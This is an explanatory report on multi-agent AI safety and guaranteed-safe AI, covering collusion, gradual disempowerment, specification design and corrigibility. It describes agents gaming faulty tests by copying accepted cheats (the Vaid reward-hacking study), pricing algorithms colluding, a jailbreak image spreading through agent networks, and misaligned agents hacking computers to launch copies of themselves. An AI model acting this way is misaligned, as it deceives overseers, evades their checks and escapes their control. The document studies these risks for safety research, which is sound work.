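These agents are contrived, but *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a more realistic version, in which capabilities are dangerous only in combination. For example, one agent might only be able to design the DNA for a toxin, and another only to order it. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools, taken from public benchmarks, and found that 42.6 percent included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. These were mostly ordinary tasks, so the figure shows how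 common such combinations are, not how often they do harm. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied the underlying problem for decades.

### Accumulation, feedback, collusion and shared errors

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of these problems. It points out that even capable agents that are each aligned with their owners, and have very similar objectives, can together produce disastrous outcomes, and its cases illustrate several ways this can happen.

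Small errors can accumulate. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how well the model could answer factual questions from the text. Accuracy fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost only about 6 percent of the answers that were still correct, which a specification for a single rewrite might well allow. Newer models would probably lose less, but any loss adds up over a long enough chain of rewrites.

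Systems can also react to one another in a feedback loop. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. This can happen if one bot always charges 1 percent less than its rival and the other always charges 30 percent more. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but together they multiply the price by about 1.29 per round, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 52 rounds.

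Feedback in financial markets can cause large losses. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause this "flash crash" but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market.

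In other cases the harm comes from systems that cooperate when they should compete. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Where two stations competed, adoption raised their margins over wholesale prices by 28 percent, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to collude. A specification could forbid algorithms from contacting rivals, but they can learn to keep prices high just by tracking how rivals' prices respond. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models also learned to divide a market between them, although nobody had told them to collude.

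Finally, systems built on the same model can share its errors. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study of networks of up to a million AI agents, in which a single image could make an agent ignore its safety rules and pass the image on. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubles at each step, one agent becomes a million in 20 steps. Hammond and colleagues expect a few similar models to power many future agents, so an input that defeats one agent may defeat most of them.

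### Gradual disempowerment

The slowest of these harms can happen without error or collusion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI seeks power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well at present partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work instead, money stops flowing mainly to workers, who then have less to spend and gain little by going on strike. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has little incentive to represent its citizens.

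Losses in one area can then cause losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford necessities such as food because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

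Labour's share of income has long been stable, even through the arrival of electricity and computers, which is some evidence against this forecast. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may outperform people at nearly all cognitive work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment could, for example, provoke a political reaction that stops that progress. But if the forecast is right, safety guarantees for individual systems would do little to prevent the outcome, because every system could be doing what its owner wants.

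### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most of the cases so far involve simple algorithms, older models or forecasts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on current models. The experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and they had to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test. They cheated if they wrote code that gave the wrong answer required to pass the test. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, usually labelled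 with whether an automatic check had accepted them.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| The record showed only honest work | 4% |
| The record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted | 94% |
| An AI reviewer had judged the cheat, and nearly always rejected it | 34% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an empty record | 32% |

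In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, while 4 of 68 team members cheated without it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. Cheating rose from 11 percent of agents in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12 percent of agents cheated after three rounds. In a separate team experiment, warnings worked much less well once the check had accepted a cheat, with 82 percent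 of agents cheating despite a warning, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

The effect did not always occur. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. All the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't establish how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary use.

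The experiments show how a bound based on tests of a single agent can mislead when that agent works in a team. An evaluator who tested the main model alone would correctly report that it cheats 7 percent of the time, but a company that relied on that figure for a team could be wrong by a factor of 13. The experiments don't show that a proof would fail in a team, because none of these agents had a quantitative guarantee. A proof that covered every record an agent might read would still hold.

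### Why these harms are missing from specifications

A specification for one system limits what that system may cause, and in these cases no single system causes much. If one of the 500 banks removes its AI, the risk of a collapse falls only from 12.9 to 12.8 percent, so each bank can truthfully say that its own system makes little difference. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this difficulty of assigning responsibility a "problem of many hands".

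The same difficulty arises in law. Hammond and colleagues note that liability often requires someone to have failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent could have expected the harm, perhaps nobody is liable. Courts can sometimes hold several parties jointly responsible, but they first have to decide who is responsible for each agent.

The baseline risk also rises as more systems are deployed. The 500th bank's guardrail compares the risk with and without its own system when 499 others are already running, so its baseline includes a 12.8 percent risk. Competition makes this worse. Suppose a company is deciding whether to replace its accountants with AI. If it refuses, a cheaper rival will take its customers and the accountants will lose their jobs anyway. Compared with that outcome, the company's AI does no harm. If every company makes the same calculation,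 all the accountants lose their jobs.

Some of these harms also occur without anyone ever violating a specification. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single responsible agent and no single defining event. Designers could choose a measurable limit, such as keeping labour's share of national income at or above 40 percent. But no single system would cause a breach, so each could pass a check against the limit.

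Dangerous abilities could also appear gradually. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence may first emerge from a network of specialised agents that pass tasks to one another, and that there may be no clear moment when it arrives. They suggest monitoring which tasks groups of agents can complete that no member could complete alone, and how quickly the number of such tasks grows.

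### Contracts between components

Engineers can already combine guarantees using assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract specifies what a component assumes about its surroundings and what the component guarantees if the assumption holds. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), an agent guarantees to issue refunds only within an authorised limit, assuming that another service gives it valid information about the limit. If that service guarantees valid information, the two contracts together establish that no refund exceeds the limit, without anyone having to analyse both components at once.

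Contracts could help in a case like Vaid's. A coding agent might guarantee not to cheat as long as its record contains no accepted cheats. The checking system would then have to guarantee that it never accepts one. Vaid recommends a similar measure, accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Contracts also help assign responsibility, because investigators can ask whether the agent broke its guarantee or its surroundings broke the assumption behind it.

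For AI agents, however, the method is at an early stage. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no general framework for verifying arbitrary groups of agents from their parts. It lists contracts for language models, whose outputs vary from run to run, as an open challenge. If contracts hold only with high probability, their chances of failure also add up. With 500 components that each have a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking their contract, the chance that at least one does could be almost 5 percent.

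In the toxin example, neither agent breaks a guarantee, because designing DNA and ordering it are both permitted. Spera points out that a contract can prevent the combination only if someone has already specified that the agents must not produce a toxin together. Contracts also don't constrain agents whose owners haven't agreed to any.

### World models that include other AI systems

Designers could instead include the other AI systems in the world model, M. In principle this solves the problem, since *Pandora's Toolbox* shows that a group of agents is one bigger agent. If every agent has a finite number of possible states, a verifier can check the whole group, but the work grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with 1,000 possible states each have 10^30 combined states.

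An easier option is to treat other AI systems like the pedestrians in the self-driving example, and require the system to stay safe as long as the others behave within some range. Designers then have to justify the range, which is harder for AI systems than for pedestrians because new models with new abilities keep arriving. The developers of those models may also not want to share details about them. Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to be an obstacle even to testing different companies' agents together.

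The number of agents can matter as much as their behaviour. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) study misaligned agents that break into computers and secretly launch more agents there. A larger population is better at hacking, so it grows faster. The population stays contained unless it exceeds some critical size, at which point growth becomes self-reinforcing. Tests on a small group therefore can't guarantee that a large one is safe. Crawley and Tanaka propose releasing gradually larger populations in controlled environments and measuring how hacking ability grows with population size to estimate the critical size.

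Changing the models can also invalidate a result. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) tested rules for deploying groups of agents and found that the safest rule for one population of models could be the least safe for another. A guarantee for a group would therefore need rechecking whenever an owner switched models.

### A shared risk budget

Regulators could set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the systems. Aviation regulators similarly split one accident limit among 100 types of failure. If society were willing to let AI double the risk of a banking collapse from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the log-odds could rise by about 0.69 in total. Each of the 500 banks could then add 0.0014, about a seventh of the original limit.

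Giving each system a share of a total risk budget addresses accumulation directly, but each share is too small to measure. To check that its system complies, a bank would have to distinguish a 0.1 percent risk of collapse from a 0.10014 percent risk. The shares also shrink as the number of systems grows, and people can copy software almost without limit. In aviation, one manufacturer is responsible for all the parts of an aircraft, but for AI somebody would need the power to count every system, give it a share and stop those that exceed it. A budget also fails if the systems interact, as the colluding petrol stations did, because together they then cause more harm than the sum of what each would cause alone.

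### Safeguards for the whole group

Sometimes it is easier to control the place where systems interact. Stock exchanges, for example, can use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Circuit breakers work without predicting what each trading algorithm will do, and engineers could prove that the halt works as designed. A halt limits the speed of a crash, though prices may keep falling when trading resumes.

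Tomašev and colleagues would build similar controls into markets where AI agents trade. The agents would have no direct access to the open internet or real financial systems, and people would check the agents' outputs before those outputs affected the outside world. The proposal combines market rules with tests of individual agents, monitoring and regulation, in the hope that these layers won't all fail for the same reason. It is not a quantitative guarantee, because nobody has calculated how likely the layers are to fail together. It also needs a shared marketplace that somebody controls, whereas gradual disempowerment would happen across whole economies and governments.

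### How far the two agendas have got

Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single Predictor and leave open whether it holds when several interact. One difficulty is that their Scaffold searches for forecasts that stay correct after being released. If two traffic services each use a Predictor, the effect of one service's warning depends on what the other tells drivers, so neither can find such a forecast without predicting what the other will say.

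Work on guaranteed-safe AI has begun to address groups of agents, but so far only as a plan for tools. In November 2025, ARIA extended the planned toolkit of its Safeguarded AI programme to "auditable multi-agent systems". In the programme's 2026 thesis, Ammann wants a common language for models that people can build from parts, with a library of results on how the parts combine. The thesis's reading list includes recent work on assume-guarantee reasoning.

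Ammann also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and others, and the thesis takes up that paper's concern. It asks whether institutions can absorb the new technology without people losing their current means of keeping those institutions working in their interest. The thesis treats this as a question for social scientists as well as engineers, and offers no specification that would settle it. The paper says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

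## Whether a safety guarantee postpones the choice of values

People disagree deeply about what a good society looks like, and a guarantee seems to offer a way to prevent an AI catastrophe without waiting for them to agree. Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, who coordinated the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI, say the framework leaves moral questions for people to decide. One objection is that a guarantee doesn't postpone the choice of values, because writing it already means taking a position on them. Bengio and colleagues concede much of this about their own design. Another objection is that postponing the choice is harmful, because a society can avoid every catastrophe and still turn out badly while it waits. Kulveit and colleagues' work on gradual disempowerment supports this second objection.

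### A curfew that passes the safety check

Suppose a health ministry uses AI to plan its response to a disease in a country of 10 million people (the figures are made up). The specification S allows at most a 1 percent chance that the disease kills 1,000 or more people in a year. One plan relies on vaccines and testing, and leaves a 1.2 percent chance. A second plan adds a four-hour curfew for everyone every evening, which cuts the chance to 0.4 percent. The verifier rejects the first plan and approves the second.

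The curfew takes away 14.6 billion hours of liberty a year. If a bad outbreak kills exactly 1,000 people, cutting its probability by 0.8 percentage points prevents eight deaths a year on average. The country therefore gives up about 1.8 billion hours, or some 2,600 lifetimes of 80 years, for each death it prevents. Some people might accept that trade-off, but nobody had to consider it because S counts only deaths.

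### Preventing catastrophe first

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a 2024 podcast interview, the host asked how the framework would handle a trolley problem in which a car must hit one of two groups of people. Goldhaber answered that the framework does not determine the right choice. A group of people would decide and write their decision into S, for example by requiring the car to save as many lives as possible. Ammann added that the aim is to give society somewhere to make such choices, not to do better moral philosophy. She wants society to choose both S and the acceptable level of risk, instead of leaving those choices to one research team.

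Bengio argues for acting before those debates are over. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody knows whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1, 1 or 90 percent, and that such uncertainty calls for precaution when the outcome could be terrible. Extinction would also permanently end every debate about values, so people who agree on little else share an interest in preventing it.

This argument works best when S forbids only disasters that almost everyone opposes. If the ministry's S limited the chance of a million deaths instead of 1,000, both plans would probably pass, and voters could decide about the curfew. But a guarantee this narrow would not stop a government from making the curfew permanent. A broader S protects people from more kinds of harm, but whoever writes it has to settle more disputes in advance.

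### What a guarantee decides in advance

Even a narrow guarantee requires someone to choose what counts as harm, what to compare it with, how much risk to allow and who should bear it. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of the harm event, H, a very difficult normative decision that people should make, and they do not try to resolve it. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that society should set the guardrail's threshold according to the kind of harm.

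These choices also affect how strong the guarantee is. Bengio and colleagues point out that more predictors usually count as dangerous when designers allow less added risk. If a stricter limit makes dangerous predictors 1,000 times as common in every band, and training favours them no more than before, the bound on the chance of getting one also rises 1,000-fold, say from one in a billion to one in a million. Designers therefore have to trade the strictness of the limit against the strength of the assurance.

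Adding liberty to S doesn't avoid such choices. Suppose the ministry also limits curfews to 100 hours per person per year, and a curfew that short reduces the chance of a bad outbreak only to 1.15 percent. No plan now meets both limits, so the ministry has to relax one. A prover can show that the limits conflict, but it can't determine which one matters more.

A safety specification can easily overlook how risk is distributed. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using AI to design ways to stabilise the climate without damaging the health of the ecosystem. Suppose two schemes would do this equally well on average, but one makes drought more likely in a single poor region. If the specification uses only global averages, both schemes pass. Average figures also hide the difference between a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for 10 million people and a one-in-1,000 risk for 10,000 people, since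 both come to ten expected deaths a year. Britain's nuclear targets distinguish such cases by limiting the risk to any one person as well as the frequency of large accidents. An AI specification could do the same if the people who write it decide that fairness between people matters.

Every safety guarantee involves a value judgement, but it can still postpone others. For example, a ministry that limits the chance of a million deaths has made a judgement that hardly anyone disputes, and it has not yet decided how much liberty is worth.

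### Doing nothing as the default

Scientist AI's choice of baseline is less obvious than its choice of H. The design treats not answering as harmless, even if people die as a result, as in the case of the vaccine maker's refused order. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer is itself risky need a separate analysis.

Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug works against a fatal disease, and a correct answer would save 100 patients. If H is "a patient dies from the drug", answering can only make H more likely, so the guardrail may block the answer. If H is "a patient dies from the disease or the drug", answering makes H less likely, so the guardrail allows it. But even with this better H, the system doesn't have to answer, because the guardrail can only block answers.

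The default therefore favours people who are already doing well over those who need something to change. It can also protect whatever arrangements exist when the system starts. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent that is penalised for large impacts compared with doing nothing. The penalty is the average change, up or down, in a set of measures, such as whether the agent's off switch still works.

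Suppose one of the measures is how freely people can move about, on a scale from 0 to 1. Imposing a curfew that lowers this from 0.9 to 0.5 adds as much to the penalty as lifting the curfew and restoring it to 0.9, because both change the measure by 0.4. The penalty therefore discourages an agent from imposing a curfew if there is none when it starts work, and equally from lifting one that is already in place. Designers could instead measure impact against a country without a curfew, but then they have to decide which state of the country is normal.

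### Whether the harm event can be imperfect

The choice of H would matter less if a rough version were good enough. Bengio and colleagues argue that H "does not need to be perfect", because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, and because training never rewards the Predictor for avoiding H.

This reply is convincing for a Predictor that only answers questions. If H omits the loss of liberty, the guardrail won't block an answer that leads a ministry to impose a curfew. The omission can do damage, but nothing in the Predictor's training pushes its answers towards curfews.

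The reply no longer holds for the agent that Bengio now wants to build, which would choose actions to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Suppose the user wants fewer infections, and the safety goal is to avoid an H that covers only deaths. If the agent compares 1,000 plans, the strictest curfews may well rank highest, because they reduce infections and deaths and the loss of liberty doesn't count. The agent selects plans partly by how well they avoid H, so H has become part of the target.

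Rejecting actions whose harm estimates are unreliable, as Bengio proposes, would not help here, because the agent would still choose the curfew even if the Predictor were perfectly accurate about infections and deaths. The designers need an H that withstands optimisation, and Bengio and colleagues accept that finding one would arguably solve alignment on its own.

### Moral advice from Scientist AI

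Designers who ask Scientist AI which harms matter have no guarantee of a correct answer. Moral statements, like most other claims, enter its training data only as records of what people said. Bengio and colleagues point out that everyone can accept a record that somebody called torture wrong, including philosophers who think that moral claims are neither true nor false. The argument for the system's accuracy covers only statements that are definitely true or false. Even if moral claims can be true, the system is not guaranteed to arrive at the moral truth, "much like human scientists themselves".

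A working Predictor could still help the ministry by estimating how many deaths the curfew would prevent, how many people would still support it after a year, or how likely a court would be to strike it down. It could also work out what follows from a value that somebody supplies. With the figures above, for example, the curfew is worthwhile only to someone who would give up 1.8 billion hours of liberty to prevent one death. The guarantee does not cover whether anyone should accept that exchange.

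The Explainer has to evaluate whether each recorded claim is true, so the designers have to decide whether "the curfew is wrong" can be true. If they decide it can, a user who asks the Predictor directly whether the curfew is wrong will get a probability, and may mistake it for a moral discovery.

Laboratory results can outweigh what most people say about a toxin. Nothing comparable exists for a moral claim, so the probability a Predictor assigns to one may largely reflect the opinions in its training data. A Predictor trained on the writings of a society that accepted slavery would have no measurement to show that the society was wrong. It might still detect contradictions in the arguments for slavery, but a consistent set of moral views can also be terrible.

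The same limit applies when a moral word appears in H. Designers could define H as many people losing their liberty unjustly, and the guardrail would account for several readings of "unjustly". But it would weight each reading according to how people use the word, so a minority with an unusual view of justice would have little influence on what the guardrail blocks.

### The cost of waiting

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that as AI approaches superintelligence, people should be about 99.999 percent sure that things will not go badly wrong. Wiblin replied that he would accept more risk, with perhaps 99 percent certainty, because AI would help to reduce other dangers. Bengio answered that his figure concerned only deceptive behaviour.

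A calculation illustrates their disagreement. Suppose advanced AI would prevent other catastrophes that together have a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year. Developers can deploy it now with a 1 percent risk of disaster, or wait until that risk has fallen to 0.001 percent. If all these disasters are equally bad, waiting is worthwhile for up to about ten years, by which time the other catastrophes have added about 1 percentage point of risk, offsetting the reduction from waiting.

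Bengio's standard is therefore easier to defend if a guarantee is close, as he believes it is. Defending it also requires a judgement about values. If deceptive AI could end humanity while the other catastrophes would leave survivors, a much longer wait could be justified.

More worryingly, society may become safe but unjust while people postpone the choice of values. Bengio told Wiblin that now that he sees a technical solution to loss of control, he considers AI dictatorship the next biggest risk, and that Scientist AI does not solve it. Gradual disempowerment is a similar problem, because people could lose influence even if every system stays within its limit on deaths. In both cases the guarantee holds, but the people who postponed the choice of values may no longer be able to make it.

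The curfew shows how postponement can make a decision harder. Anyone who wants to end it has to get S changed first, because the plan without a curfew fails the check. The curfew also prevents evening meetings, which makes it harder to campaign for the change. After ten years, the ministry would have plenty of data about life under the curfew and little recent data about life without it. A cautious world model would then have to include a wider range of possible outcomes for ending the curfew, so ending it could look riskier every year.

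It would help if S expired every year, because supporters of the curfew would then have to win the argument again, instead of its opponents having to overturn a certified plan. Proofs that take less work make it practical to verify a system against a revised S, but people still need the political power to revise it. Expiry dates don't help with decisions that can't be reversed, so postponement is safest when S also limits irreversible changes, and whoever writes S then has to say which changes those are.

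### Choosing a specification together

Under the 2024 definition of guaranteed-safe AI, collective deliberation should "ideally" determine the acceptable risks. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with other safety-critical industries, where developers have to state the assumptions behind their safety calculations, and regulators and the public can reject those assumptions. Because of the word "ideally", a company could write S without consulting anyone outside it and still claim to meet the definition.

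Deliberation can also fail to produce an answer. Suppose three equally large groups of voters rank a strict limit on deaths, a strict limit on curfews, and a compromise:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Limit deaths | Compromise | Limit curfews |
| B | Compromise | Limit curfews | Limit deaths |
| C | Limit curfews | Limit deaths | Compromise |

Two of the three groups prefer limiting deaths to the compromise, two prefer the compromise to limiting curfews, and two prefer limiting curfews to limiting deaths. Every option loses to another, so if voters compare two options and then put the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result. Discussion may change people's rankings, but whoever organises the process can greatly influence S, which is why ARIA's funding of work on collective decision-making is useful. That work can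 compare voting rules and ways of running discussions, though choosing between them also involves values, such as how much protection a minority should get.

Somebody also has to decide who takes part. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio proposed that a coalition of perhaps ten governments should control the most advanced AI, so that none of them could dominate the rest. Wiblin objected that the coalition could oppress everyone else, or that its leaders could turn against their own citizens. Bengio replied that it should start with democracies that commit to a clear mission and eventually include the whole world, though he did not claim this was certain to work. If such a coalition chose H, the people outside it would at first bear risks they had no part in setting.

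Designers could instead try to have the AI learn people's values as it works. Dalrymple and colleagues mention defining harm by how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. This saves the designers from judging each case, but they still have to decide who is wise, and the world model has to predict how those people would judge the outcome.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the AI and a person as players in a game with the same goal. Only the person knows the goal, so the AI has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. A verifier could then check that the AI benefits the person, whatever the goal turns out to be.

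This approach comes closest to a real postponement, since people can supply the value judgements while the system runs. But it assumes a known relationship between what people do and what they want. People who stay at home because the police patrol the streets behave much like people who enjoy quiet evenings, so an AI that learned from the ministry's data might conclude that people had come to like the curfew. It would also need some rule for combining the wishes of 10 million people, which raises the problem of voting again.

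### A small set of core values

Nayebi would give the AI only a few values. He calls corrigibility, or remaining open to correction and shutdown, an "amoral" target that doesn't require anyone to write down all of human morality. By the definition he uses, a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from shutting it down, doesn't try to get itself shut down, builds only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its job.

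He has a mathematical reason for keeping the set small. His earlier work, as he summarises it, showed that aligning an agent with too many objectives runs into basic limits of complexity, even if the agent has unlimited computing power and the alignment only has to be approximate. A rough count suggests why the number matters, since five values can conflict in 10 pairs and 100 values in 4,950. This is a practical argument for leaving most values out of the machine even if people agree about them.

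Nayebi also proves that no single reward score can make an agent meet all five conditions in every environment where it could tamper with its reward, or where the score favours some catastrophes. His agent therefore has five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. Deference, which means waiting for a person's permission.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Truthfulness.
4. Low impact.
5. Usefulness at its task.

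Each score has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that usefulness can't outweigh safety. Suppose the weights are 35 for deference, 30 for preserving the off switch, 22 for truthfulness, 21 for low impact and 1 for usefulness. The scores for deference, truthfulness and usefulness run from −1 to 1, and the score for low impact runs from −1 to 0. An agent that acts without permission loses 35 × 2 = 70 points for deference and can gain at most 44 + 21 + 2 = 67 points for truthfulness, low impact and usefulness. It can't gain points for the off switch, because waiting doesn't damage the switch, so the agent always waits.

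In practice, neural networks would have to learn these scores. Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure in a single step is then at most a constant times the errors in learning and planning. He extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves. The guarantee is useful only if those errors are small, which developers would have to establish by other means.

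This proposal leaves the choice of values more open than the others here, because people can change their minds and the agent will comply. But the order of the scores is itself a moral position. It puts obedience above truthfulness and restraint, and it doesn't specify whose permission counts. A corrigible agent would keep enforcing the curfew over the objections of the people at home until the minister told it to stop.

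Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. An agent can obey every command and do harm on balance, or resist shutdown and do good on balance. His design secures a benefit under two further conditions. Shutting down must not be harmful on average, and the person in charge must stop the agent whenever its action is expected to be less useful than stopping. But the score that measures usefulness at the task also defines the benefit. If the ministry's score counts only deaths, a minister who meets the second condition perfectly will leave the curfew in place.
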